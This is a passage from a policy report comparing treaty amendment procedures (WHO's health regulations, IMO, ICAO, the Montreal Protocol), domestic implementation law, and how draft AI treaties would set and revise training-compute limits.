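The new minimum is six months shorter than MARPOL's and eight months shorter than the ordinary minimum under SOLAS. It is shorter than before partly because governments now have two months, instead of six, to prepare once they know who has rejected an amendment.

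The Assembly could not apply the new deadlines to the amendment that created them. Governments had the old 18 months to reject it, until 1 December 2023, and it entered into force after the old 24 months, on 31 May 2024 (WHO, 2022). The change would save one year on each later amendment. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this two-year wait by choosing a short period at the start.

Four states rejected the shorter deadlines: Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia. New Zealand did so in November 2023 to give a newly elected government time to consider the change, according to its Ministry of Health. All four kept the old periods for later amendments. This is a safeguard, because a state's time to object can be shortened only after it has had the full old period to reject the change. Otherwise, a majority could cut the deadline to a few weeks and then push through another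 amendment before the minority had time to respond. The drawback is that WHO has to run two timetables for each amendment.

### The first amendments under the new deadlines

The Assembly adopted a much larger set of amendments on 1 June 2024, one day after the shorter deadlines entered into force. These amendments created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for the most serious outbreaks. They also set up a committee of the parties to help carry out the regulations, and a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries.

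The Assembly adopted them by consensus, but several governments made clear that they had not yet decided whether to accept them. Slovakia dissociated itself from the amendments, and Russia stressed the right to reject them, according to the Third World Network, an organisation that follows negotiations for developing countries. Britain was about to hold an election and the Netherlands had a caretaker government, and both said their next governments would decide. Health Policy Watch's *The world has won* adds that Argentina reserved the right not to implement the changes.

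The Director-General sent the notice on 19 September 2024, 110 days after adoption. In 2022, the notice went out within three days. The 2024 text was far longer, and WHO probably needed time to check it in six languages, but sending the notice within three days again would have brought the amendments into force in early June 2025 instead of September. An AI agreement could prevent such a delay by also setting a deadline for the notice.

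A party's deadline for the new amendments depended on whether it had rejected those of 2022 (WHO, 2024). The table includes the 2014 amendment, which made yellow fever vaccination certificates valid for life.

| Amendment | Adopted | Last day to reject | In force | Months from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever certificates | May 2014 | January 2016 | July 2016 | 25 |
| Shorter deadlines | May 2022 | December 2023 | May 2024 | 24 |
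| 2024 amendments, most parties | June 2024 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 15 |
| 2024 amendments, the four that kept the old periods | June 2024 | March 2026 | September 2026 | 27 |

The new deadlines brought these amendments into force exactly a year sooner for most parties. The whole process was still slow, taking almost three years from when the EU's member states submitted their proposals on 30 September 2022. Negotiation took 20 months of that time.

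### Who rejected them

The United States had proposed the shorter deadline under an earlier president. It sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025).

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave their reasons in a joint statement published by the US health department, HHS. They argued that the amendments greatly expanded WHO's authority, used vague terms and would give WHO undue influence over American health policy. They also said the public had too little say in the drafting, and that the amendments did nothing about political influence on WHO during outbreaks, above all from China. The United States had already announced that it was leaving WHO, but the amendments would have bound it anyway, according to the statement.

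The South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, maintains that the amendments give WHO no new powers and that the real challenge is to carry them out. This is the better reading on the question of powers, because WHO's recommendations to governments in an emergency remain non-binding. The American complaint about vague terms has more merit. For example, the amendments commit governments to support fair access to vaccines and other health products, but only within their laws and available resources, which leaves a lot of room for argument about what they must do.

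Several rejections of the 2024 amendments had less to do with their content than with the deadline. The European Commission's July 2026 proposal, *Forslag til Rådets afgørelse om den holdning, der skal indtages* (2026), lists five EU countries that had rejected the amendments: Austria, Czechia, Italy, the Netherlands and Slovakia. The EU's Council had asked all member states to accept them. Austria, Czechia and the Netherlands explained that they could not finish their national approval procedures in time.

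Germany had also rejected the amendments, but it withdrew its rejection after its parliament approved them in November 2025. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* describes that vote. A state can withdraw a rejection at any time, so a government that needs more time can reject an amendment first and accept it later.

These lists give a rough count of the states bound by the amendments. When the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, the regulations had 197 parties, made up of WHO's 194 members and the Holy See, Liechtenstein and Palestine. The amendments did not yet apply to the four states on the old timetable, or to the United States, Austria, Czechia, Germany and Italy, so they bound at most 188 parties. By late 2026 Germany had joined and the old timetable had run out. If Iran and New Zealand let their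 deadline pass without rejecting the amendments, six of these nine states remained outside and the amendments bound 191 parties. The true figures are probably a little lower, since other governments, including Israel's, also announced rejections.

The United States left WHO in January 2026, and it is doubtful whether even the older version of the regulations still binds it. The European Commission describes the regulations as binding on WHO's members and the three other parties, which would exclude the United States.

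### Refusing a change and staying in

A state that rejects an amendment remains bound by the version it had before, so at least three versions of the regulations are in use. Most parties apply the 2024 text. Italy, Austria and Czechia apply the text as amended in 2022, and Slovakia applies the text from before the 2022 amendments, which has longer deadlines.

Rejection has few consequences for a government. Unlike an objection at IMO or a difference at ICAO, it puts no certificates at risk. This may be why governments accepted such a fast procedure for rules on a sensitive subject. By contrast, WHO's Pandemic Agreement had no date of entry into force when the Assembly adopted it in May 2025, because the Assembly acted under a different article of the constitution and the agreement needs 60 ratifications.

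The split probably does limited harm in outbreaks. A state that rejected the 2024 amendments still has to report a dangerous outbreak under the older text, and other states benefit from its report. A similar split would do more harm to a training-compute limit, because WHO's procedure could bind most states to a new limit within 16 months of a proposal without binding the few that host large AI developers.

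### The dispute over silence

Critics of the procedure argue that silence is not consent and that a government should not acquire new duties by failing to act. Members of the Dutch lower house argued about this on 17 December 2025, when they debated whether to approve the 2022 amendment after all (Tweede Kamer, *Goedkeuring aangenomen wijzigingen van de Internationale Gezondheidsregeling*, 2025). Van Meetelen, a member of the right-wing PVV, said that shorter deadlines mean more pressure and less time to analyse the risks, and that whoever shortens them shifts the balance of decision-making. She also asked the minister to name one historical event that made the change necessary.

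The old deadlines did not delay any urgent amendment during the pandemic, because governments only began negotiating the large package of amendments in late 2022. The case for the shorter period is that an urgent amendment might be needed in the next pandemic.

Defenders reply that no government is caught unawares, because each has a vote in the Assembly, receives formal notice and can reject an amendment for any reason. Any member could have called for a vote in 2024, but none did. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had used its ten months to review the amendments across government and had then let all of them take effect. Governments do use their right to refuse, as the rejections of 2025 show. In the Dutch debate, another member said it was factually wrong to claim that parliament would lose its chance to intervene, because it could still discuss every amendment.

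This answers the objection better for governments than for parliaments. A minister who wants an amendment can let the deadline pass, and legislators may have had no chance to stop it. In Australia, the committee that examines treaties began an inquiry into the 2024 amendments, but the inquiry lapsed when parliament ended before an election. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the new committee received the amendments on 29 July 2025, ten days after the deadline for rejecting them. It held its hearing on 23 October, when they had been in force elsewhere for a month. Four organised campaigns sent the committee more than 14,000 submissions, too late to affect whether the government rejected the amendments in time.

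A longer deadline might not solve this. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that ten months should normally be enough, because parliament approves such an amendment by staying silent unless it demands a vote within 30 days. If it does, the government needs a bill, which can take much longer. For the 2024 amendments, the government promised from the start to seek parliament's explicit approval. It had 18 months instead of ten, because it had rejected the 2022 change, but it still could not finish in time.

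The bill to approve the 2022 amendment took even longer. The Dutch Senate passed it on 8 December 2026, more than four and a half years after the Assembly adopted the shorter deadlines, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Wijziging Internationale Gezondheidsregeling aangenomen* (2026). The senators voted down a motion that would have required the government to reject an amendment whenever parliament demanded a vote on it. This rule would have given legislators as much time as they wanted without making other countries wait.

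## What national law requires before a fast update takes effect

A treaty binds states, but each country's constitution and statutes determine whether it also binds companies or lets officials stop them. A parliament that lets an international amendment through without objecting may therefore still have to pass a law before anyone in the country must obey it.

A country can have an international duty that its own courts do not enforce. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate, and that it had to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international duty to comply, but held that neither the ruling nor the president's memorandum was binding on state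 courts. Texas executed José Medellín that August. According to FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution*, a treaty is domestic law in the United States only if Congress has passed a statute to implement it, or if the treaty is self-executing, meaning that its parties intended it to apply directly and the country ratified it on those terms.

### Three ways to change the law at home

In Britain, a treaty doesn't change anyone's rights or duties until Parliament legislates. Ministers used to write new regulations for each IMO amendment, and they fell years behind. In 2015 Parliament added section 306A to the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, which lets regulations refer to an international instrument as modified from time to time. Lawyers call this an ambulatory reference because it changes with the treaty. If regulations refer to a SOLAS chapter this way, an amendment to it can become British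 law on the day it binds Britain, without new regulations.

This is the fastest of the three arrangements, but Parliament gives up its vote on each change. Breaking shipping regulations is often a crime, so an IMO committee can in effect alter what British criminal law forbids. Section 306A also doesn't help with older regulations that refer to a fixed version of a treaty, and ministers have to replace those regulations one by one.

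The US Clean Air Act relies on a regulator to apply treaty changes to companies. Section 606, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue a stricter schedule if the parties change the Montreal Protocol to cut a substance faster than American law does. EPA must first publish a proposal and consider public comments, and the section sets no deadline for finishing. Anyone may petition EPA to act. It then has 180 days to answer and, if it agrees, another year to issue the rule. A petitioner could therefore wait about 18 months, although an adjustment usually binds the United States eight to ten months after adoption.

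In practice EPA has timed its rules to the dates when cuts begin. It issued a rule limiting CFCs, halons and two solvents on 30 July 1992, according to EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*. The parties brought the phase-out forward that November, and EPA followed with a faster schedule in December 1993. By then the adjustment had been binding for more than two months, but the first new cuts were three weeks away. After the HCFC adjustment of September 2007, EPA took almost 27 months and again finished just before the cuts began. An urgent compute limit would leave much less time. A statute for AI could let the regulator issue a temporary rule at once and take comments afterwards.

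Under the third arrangement, the legislature passes a new law for each change. Congress did this for methyl bromide, a pesticide that the parties agreed in September 1997 to phase out in developed countries by 2005. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, describes how Congress told EPA to follow the protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and to be no stricter. Congress passed the law thirteen months after the parties' meeting and more than four months after the adjustment became binding. The law relaxed American policy, because EPA had planned to end production in 2001. Since the law names a date, EPA would probably have to go back to Congress if the parties tightened the schedule again.

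### The methyl bromide case

The same judgment is the main American authority on whether later decisions by a treaty's parties bind a regulator. The protocol lets developed countries keep using methyl bromide after 2004 for purposes that the parties agree are critical. In February 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked that November and called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004, where they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005. It could newly produce or import 7,659 tonnes of this and had to take the other 1,283 from existing stocks.

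The parties required governments to take available stocks into account, and an earlier decision allowed new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their needs. EPA's December 2004 rule nevertheless allowed the full 7,659 tonnes. American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the year's entire allowance. EPA declined to disclose the size of the stocks and let users without an exemption draw on them.

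The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer. The court at first dismissed the case because the risk to NRDC's members seemed trivial, but changed its mind after seeing better figures. The members' lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule was between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000, so two to four of the nearly half a million members could expect to develop it.

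NRDC still lost. The Clean Air Act allows exemptions only as far as they are consistent with the protocol, and the protocol lets the parties decide on critical uses. NRDC argued that the parties' decisions therefore limited what EPA could permit. The court replied that nothing in the protocol makes such decisions binding in national courts. It called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree", which courts don't usually enforce even in a contract. The decisions added details that the treaty lacked, rather than explaining unclear words in it. The parties had also seen EPA's rule and approved the next year's exemptions without starting the protocol's procedure for non-compliance.

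The court also worried that if the decisions were law, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. To avoid ruling on that constitutional question, the court read the decisions as part of "an ongoing international political commitment". It imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, followed by a meeting where the parties agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. It said nobody would think the meeting had changed American law.

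The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the imaginary treaty does not mention speed limits, whereas the Montreal Protocol bans methyl bromide except in the amounts that the parties permit. If the parties' decisions had no legal effect, there would be no exemption, and EPA could not have allowed any methyl bromide. It would make more sense to treat the amounts as binding, because the treaty refers to them, and only the added conditions as political. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), published a week after the judgment, also questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments.

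The ruling does not settle the status of adjustments. NRDC and EPA agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. The D.C. Circuit noted that Congress had defined the protocol to include adjustments the parties adopt, which gives adjustments a statutory basis that the exemption decisions lacked. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited". But the constitutional concern applies to adjustments at least as strongly, since they change the treaty text without the Senate, and no court seems to have decided the question. Section 606 makes the concern less pressing, because EPA applies an adjustment to companies through a regulation that Congress authorized it to make. An American law on AI could reduce the same doubt by naming the international council's decisions on compute and requiring a regulator to put them into effect.

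### Whether a state can consent in advance

The court's worry reflects a broader objection that a state should be bound only by what it has accepted. The American law professor Curtis Bradley examined the constitutional side of this objection in a 2006 paper on unratified treaty amendments. Bélanger and Morin cite the paper among the work of analysts who worry about lost consent. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. If other governments can later change the treaty by vote, the country can be bound by a text the Senate never approved.

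Fast amendment also favours ministers over legislators, as the dispute over the health regulations showed. Bradley (2007) makes a related argument in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, about treaties that a president has signed but not ratified. Bradley observes that many people who favour more international law also want to restrain the executive, and often don't notice that the two aims can conflict.

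According to Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, Bradley has since concluded that the constitutional problems usually fade once one looks at the legislation, court decisions and past practice around a treaty. For example, if the owner of a private site refuses entry to inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress requires a warrant from an American judicial official. Bradley also relies on treating international decisions as not self-executing, which leaves domestic institutions to put them into effect. Julian Ku, in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013), thinks this can handle most delegations to international bodies, and would apply the same constitutional limits to them as to domestic delegations. Treating a fast update this way has the drawback of adding a domestic step before it takes effect.

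*Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer 2007) discusses lawmaking between states and calls a rule nonconsensual if it binds a state that has not ratified or otherwise affirmatively accepted it. Defenders of such rules argue that the state consented in advance by joining a treaty that contained the procedure for making them. Helfer cites the German jurist Christian Tomuschat, who dismissed this argument as "a pure legal fiction" because a state that accepts majority voting has not accepted the substance of every later amendment.

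Helfer argues on practical grounds that a government that never wanted a rule has more reason to break it, and that international law has no police to stop it. The government could try to renegotiate or leave the treaty, but he expects it to break the rule instead. Binding every state by vote may therefore reduce the number that comply, even though the rule applies to more of them.

Helfer draws on a 2002 article on environmental treaties by Jutta Brunnée, a law professor who is less troubled by conferences of the parties, the regular meetings at which members develop a treaty. She considers ordinary treaty-making "too sluggish" for global environmental problems. She also finds that states have kept a good deal of control, because treaties that drop ratification usually either let a state opt out or require consensus, with the Montreal Protocol a rare exception.

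The case for advance consent is strongest where a state could see from the treaty what might change. The full phase-out of CFCs was a very large change for the chemical industry, but governments could foresee it because the 1987 text already allowed adjustments to the limits on those chemicals. The case is much weaker for IMO's Net-Zero Framework, because a state that accepted MARPOL's air-pollution annex in the early 2000s knew that technical limits might tighten but could hardly have foreseen a charge on emissions. By this test, a state that accepts a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a power to lower it has fairly consented to 10^25. A cut to 10^23 would stop a large part of the industry, and it would be hard to argue that the state's parliament had already agreed to that.

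The United Nations Security Council made perhaps the boldest use of advance consent seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when its fifteen members voted unanimously for Resolution 1373. The resolution required all UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Helfer points out that its core provisions came from a convention that only four states had ratified. Every member had agreed when it joined the UN to obey the Council, but until then the Council had used its binding powers to deal with particular crises, not to make general rules. Governments still had to pass their own criminal laws, which took some of them years.

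Helfer thinks such rules can work for terrorism because one safe haven endangers every state, so each gains by complying if the others do too. On the environment, a state often gains most if others make cuts and it doesn't. A compute limit could resemble either case. A government that fears a dangerous model wherever it is trained would want every country under the limit, including its own, while one that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rivals would prefer to be the only exception. Helfer adds that states had used these procedures for the environment only where they largely agreed, so nobody knew how well they would work in a deep dispute. We can't tell from IMO's experience since 2025, because governments never voted on adoption.

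A legislature can also protect its right to consent by controlling how its government votes. Amendments to the International Monetary Fund's articles can bind every member once three fifths of the members, with 85 percent of the votes, accept them. The United States holds more than 15 percent of the votes, so it can block an amendment, and American law forbids the government to accept one unless Congress authorises it. Congress could insist on the same arrangement for compute limits, but updates would then have to wait for Congress to act.

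### How the EU prepares its vote

The EU has to agree on a position before the international vote and carry out the result afterward. Under Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, ministers from the member states must adopt a common position, proposed by the European Commission, before a body set up by an international agreement makes a rule with legal effects. The requirement applies even where the EU is not a member of the body, as at ICAO, where member states vote on its behalf. It also covers non-binding texts that could decisively influence EU legislation. Votes on compute limits would very likely fall under it, since the EU already has a law on AI.

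The European Commission used to propose a separate decision for each ICAO session. For example, its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022) of 17 January covers ten amendments that ICAO's Council was due to consider at one session. But ICAO's rules let papers arrive between ten days and 24 hours before a session. In October the Commission warned that this could leave too little time for the decision that EU law requires, and suggested a quicker method in a second *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022). Ministers would approve guiding principles for several years at once, and the Commission would then send them a short written position to discuss and approve for each session.

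The October proposal would also give ministers time to check the differences that member states report to ICAO. The Commission would have to send ministers the list at least two months before ICAO's deadline for reporting differences. The Chicago Convention allows only 60 days after ICAO adopts a rule, so the list would be due on about the day of adoption. The timetable can work only if ICAO sets later deadlines.

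If governments receive a proposal six months ahead, as at IMO, the EU can prepare at the same time as everyone else, and its procedure need not add any time. If an AI council met at short notice to order a temporary limit, the procedure could add weeks. Standing principles like those for ICAO would reduce this delay if ministers had approved them before the emergency.

An agreed position does not change EU law either. In the January proposal, the amendment on electronic pilot licences would require the EU to revise its own regulations, while the one on warning systems for runway overruns matched existing EU rules.

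### Who can change the rules on AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the clearest power to update a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with advances in technology, such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

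The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it makes under a power granted by the EU's legislators. It consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comment. Once it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the member states' ministers have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect, so the EU has its own form of tacit acceptance. A change would take about five months from draft to legal effect, or eight with an extension, plus the time the Commission needs to study the question. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power. It can also designate a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which should be faster.

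A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition of these models every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the threshold itself. New York's law, due to apply from January 2027, sets the same threshold in its statute, so presumably only the legislature could change it.

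The federal government briefly had a more flexible arrangement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and required the Secretary of Commerce to update that threshold regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not put a similar power in a statute. Where an agency does have such a power, as in export law, it can act quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department issued sweeping controls on advanced chips for China, and all the main parts took effect within two weeks. But that power does not cover a company training a model in the United States with its own chips, because nothing is exported.

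China's main rules on generative AI contain no compute threshold for a regulator to change. They apply only to services offered to the public, so developers who do not offer one are exempt. Chinese regulators can write new rules quickly, however. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of these rules on 11 April 2023, and the final version, issued with six other agencies, took effect about four months later, on 15 August.

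| Place | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, unless Parliament or ministers object | 5 to 8 months from a draft |
| California | 10^26 operations | The legislature | Often most of a year |
| New York | 10^26 operations | The legislature | No fixed time |
| US federal law | None in force | Congress would have to create one | No fixed time |
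| China | None in the main rules | Regulators could probably add one | About 4 months, judging by 2023 |

The thresholds in the EU, California and New York determine which developers have extra duties. None of them caps training, so if the Commission lowered the EU's threshold to 10^24 FLOP, more companies would have to assess and report on their models, but they could still train them. To enforce a first international limit, the EU and the United States would almost certainly need new legislation. In the same legislation, they could authorize a regulator to apply later limits, as Congress did for ozone in 1990. Otherwise, the legislature would have to act again each time the limit was lowered.

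## What drafts of an AI treaty say about updating limits

A national regulator can apply a new international limit quickly only if somebody has the power to set one. The existing treaty on AI gives nobody that power. Several drafts do, but they differ on who should hold it.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature that September. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the organisation. A year after opening, it had more than a dozen signatories but fewer than five ratifications.

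The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the text that went to governments for approval that March, commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and mostly leaves them to choose how. It sets no limit on compute. It also excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Because developers train a model before they release it, a training-compute limit would largely fall outside the treaty. The provision closest to a limit requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

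The parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention could negotiate a protocol containing a compute limit, but states would have to ratify it. Changing the limit later would be even harder if the protocol copied Article 28, the convention's amendment article. Under Article 28, the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, which then enters into force only after every party has accepted it. One party could block a new limit by not replying, much as Russia held up Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 28 is a reasonable rule for broad principles, which seldom need updating, but the parties could not rely on it to change a number within months.

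### An early draft with a yearly review

The idea of a treaty limit that the parties keep revising goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), a draft written with Akash Wasil. The draft would ban models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and require parties to regulate those above 10^21. It calls these thresholds "imperfect proxies" and says that dangerous models will need less compute over time, so the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold.

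The draft has no voting rule for this meeting and no article on amendments, so it is unclear whether the parties could change the number at the meeting itself. If they could not, the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply, and a new limit would bind only the states that ratified it. The parties also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency that would adjust both thresholds. That could be much faster, but the draft leaves how the agency would make decisions to those negotiations.

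### Two versions of one draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task), has published two versions of a draft agreement. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The writers admit in the draft's introduction that they are "not well-versed in international law". In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a reworked version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

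Both versions ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training runs on existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Developers need approval for smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. In both versions, a technical body headed by a Director-General proposes changes to the limits, and an Executive Council of states decides on them. The versions differ mainly in who sits on the council and how it votes.

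| | Web version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which can add others |
| Vote on a new limit | A majority, if 24 hours bring no consensus | Consensus |
| Exemptions above the limit | Two thirds of the council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes |
| Approval of runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Automatic if the technical body does not respond within 30 days | In writing, from American and Chinese inspectors |
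| Amendments to the treaty itself | Acceptance by all parties, or no rejection within 90 days if the council recommends the change | The council alone |

No state has a veto over limits in the web version. A change needs eight votes if all fifteen members vote, and six if only the minimum of ten attend. The council could change a limit within a day or so of a proposal, even if the United States and China both opposed it. But most of the companies that the limit would affect are in those two countries, which would have to let states with no large developers decide what their companies may train. Helfer's warning that a government is more likely to break a rule it never wanted would apply most to them.

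Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can respond fastest if few states have to approve a change. A council of two also makes it easier for the United States and China to join, since neither could be bound against its will. However, either could block a lower limit, and the one whose companies were ahead might well want to. Any state added to the council would also have a veto.

The other parties would have no vote. The two council members could also amend the treaty, and their amendments would bind every party without ratification. Bélanger and Morin found very few procedures that can bind a state to a change it never accepted, and this one would go further than most. A party that objected could leave on 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips.

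Inspectors from both countries must approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, which weakens the veto. If China blocked a cut in the limit from 10^24 to 10^23, American inspectors could still refuse every Chinese run between those two numbers, and Chinese inspectors would presumably do the same to American runs. These refusals might produce the lower limit in practice, or they might wreck the agreement.

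### The thirty-day order

Both versions let the Director-General act without waiting for the council if "inaction poses a security risk". The Director-General can then immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that parties must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. ICAO's power bank rule also applied immediately, but only after ICAO's Council had voted on it.

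The old limit returns after thirty days unless the council acts, whereas under tacit acceptance a change takes effect unless enough states object. In the web version, a majority can decide the matter quickly, so the thirty days mainly give staff time to collect evidence. In the paper, either the United States or China can end the order on day thirty by withholding its consent. Another clause gives each of them a veto over the technical body's decisions, but the draft doesn't make clear whether this covers an emergency order in its first thirty days. If it does, either country could end an order within hours.

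Neither version defines a security risk or requires the Director-General to give reasons, consult experts or publish evidence. Neither caps the size of the change, so one official could cut the compute limit to a thousandth of its level. The texts also don't forbid a second order on day thirty-one, so the Director-General could maintain a limit that the council had never approved. The council could dismiss the Director-General, but the web version requires a two-thirds vote and the paper requires the United States and China to agree.

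A developer could also be halfway through a lawful run when the limit changed. Both versions require a party to halt any run it discovers above the limit, with no exception for runs that began under the old one. Both also presume that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. Parties may respond with sabotage or military force as a last resort, and in an emergency they need not try sanctions first. An order lowering the limit could therefore immediately turn a legal training run into possible grounds for an attack. This is a strong argument for a short wind-down period for existing runs and an independent review within days.

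The technical body has another emergency power, which lets it pause a training run, or a whole "class of training runs", if monitoring shows worrying capabilities, until it considers them safe. This power has no thirty-day limit. Pausing a broadly defined class could have much the same effect as lowering the limit, so a Director-General who expected to lose a council vote might pause a class of runs instead.

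Tests of models trained within the limits are supposed to show when the limits need revising, but neither version says which results should lead to which changes. The versions also differ in how much evidence council members would see. In the paper, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China. *If Anyone Builds It* protects developers' secrets more strictly and promises governments at most a summary of the results. Fifteen governments might then have 24 hours to agree on a limit without seeing the evidence behind it.

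### A threshold for audits instead of a ban

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that depends less on choosing the right compute threshold. Above the threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. Public AI safety institutes would examine the models during development, and governments would have to pause any model that the institutes considered unacceptably risky. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold.

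An outdated threshold would do less harm here than under a ban, because the institutes would decide whether to stop a model by evaluating the model itself. They would still miss some dangerous models if the threshold were too high, and waste time on harmless ones if it were too low. But Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that, when they wrote, nobody knew how to make such evaluations reliable and comprehensive. An institute might also get full access only to models from its own country, so other governments would have to trust its judgement of companies it may want to see succeed.

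The proposal does not specify whether the institutes would vote on a new threshold, need consensus or each set their own. This matters particularly for China, whose participation Scholefield and colleagues consider essential. At the time, China had no official institute, only five bodies that performed similar functions between them.

Their review of earlier proposals suggests that agreement would be difficult. The proposed thresholds for regulation range from 10^21 FLOP in Miotti's draft to 10^25 in one by the campaign group PauseAI, a ten-thousandfold difference. Proposals also differ on how often to revise the thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest doing so as often as "every couple of months" instead of once a year.

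### When to relax the limits

Most of this work focuses on imposing limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when the parties should relax them. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and its restrictions should end. The agreements mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

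All the possible conditions for lifting the limits have weaknesses. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one. Requiring experts to agree would tie the decision more closely to the real risk, but governments may not want to let experts decide.

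Technical tests can also make an AI system seem safer than it is. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past one system's safeguards. None of them got harmful answers on all ten test cases, but after the trial opened to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke therefore recommends deciding later on the conditions for relaxing the limits. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would have to agree to the conditions, and if they could not, they might extend the agreement by two years or end it.

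An extension also needs agreement, so a party that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposal and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide if unanimity seems unlikely. The limits could also stay in force until the parties voted to relax them, although states might be less willing to sign an agreement with no end date.

Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He bases this period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took around four months, so a party that gave notice at once could train larger models by the time the other state's data centre was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile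 of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements.

Miotti proposes six months' notice for withdrawal, and both MIRI versions propose twelve. The length of notice also affects updates to limits. With four months' notice, a party could soon escape a new limit that it had voted against. If raising an outdated limit took longer than four months, leaving would also be quicker than waiting for the change. A long notice period prevents these quick exits, but it makes a government more cautious about giving a council power over the limit.

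### What the drafts borrow from older treaties

None of these drafts would update its compute limits through a procedure like IMO's tacit acceptance, ICAO's majority disapproval or the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, names ICAO and IMO as models, but mainly for ways to make states comply. Under its proposal, an international organisation would certify that a country oversees its AI developers properly, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

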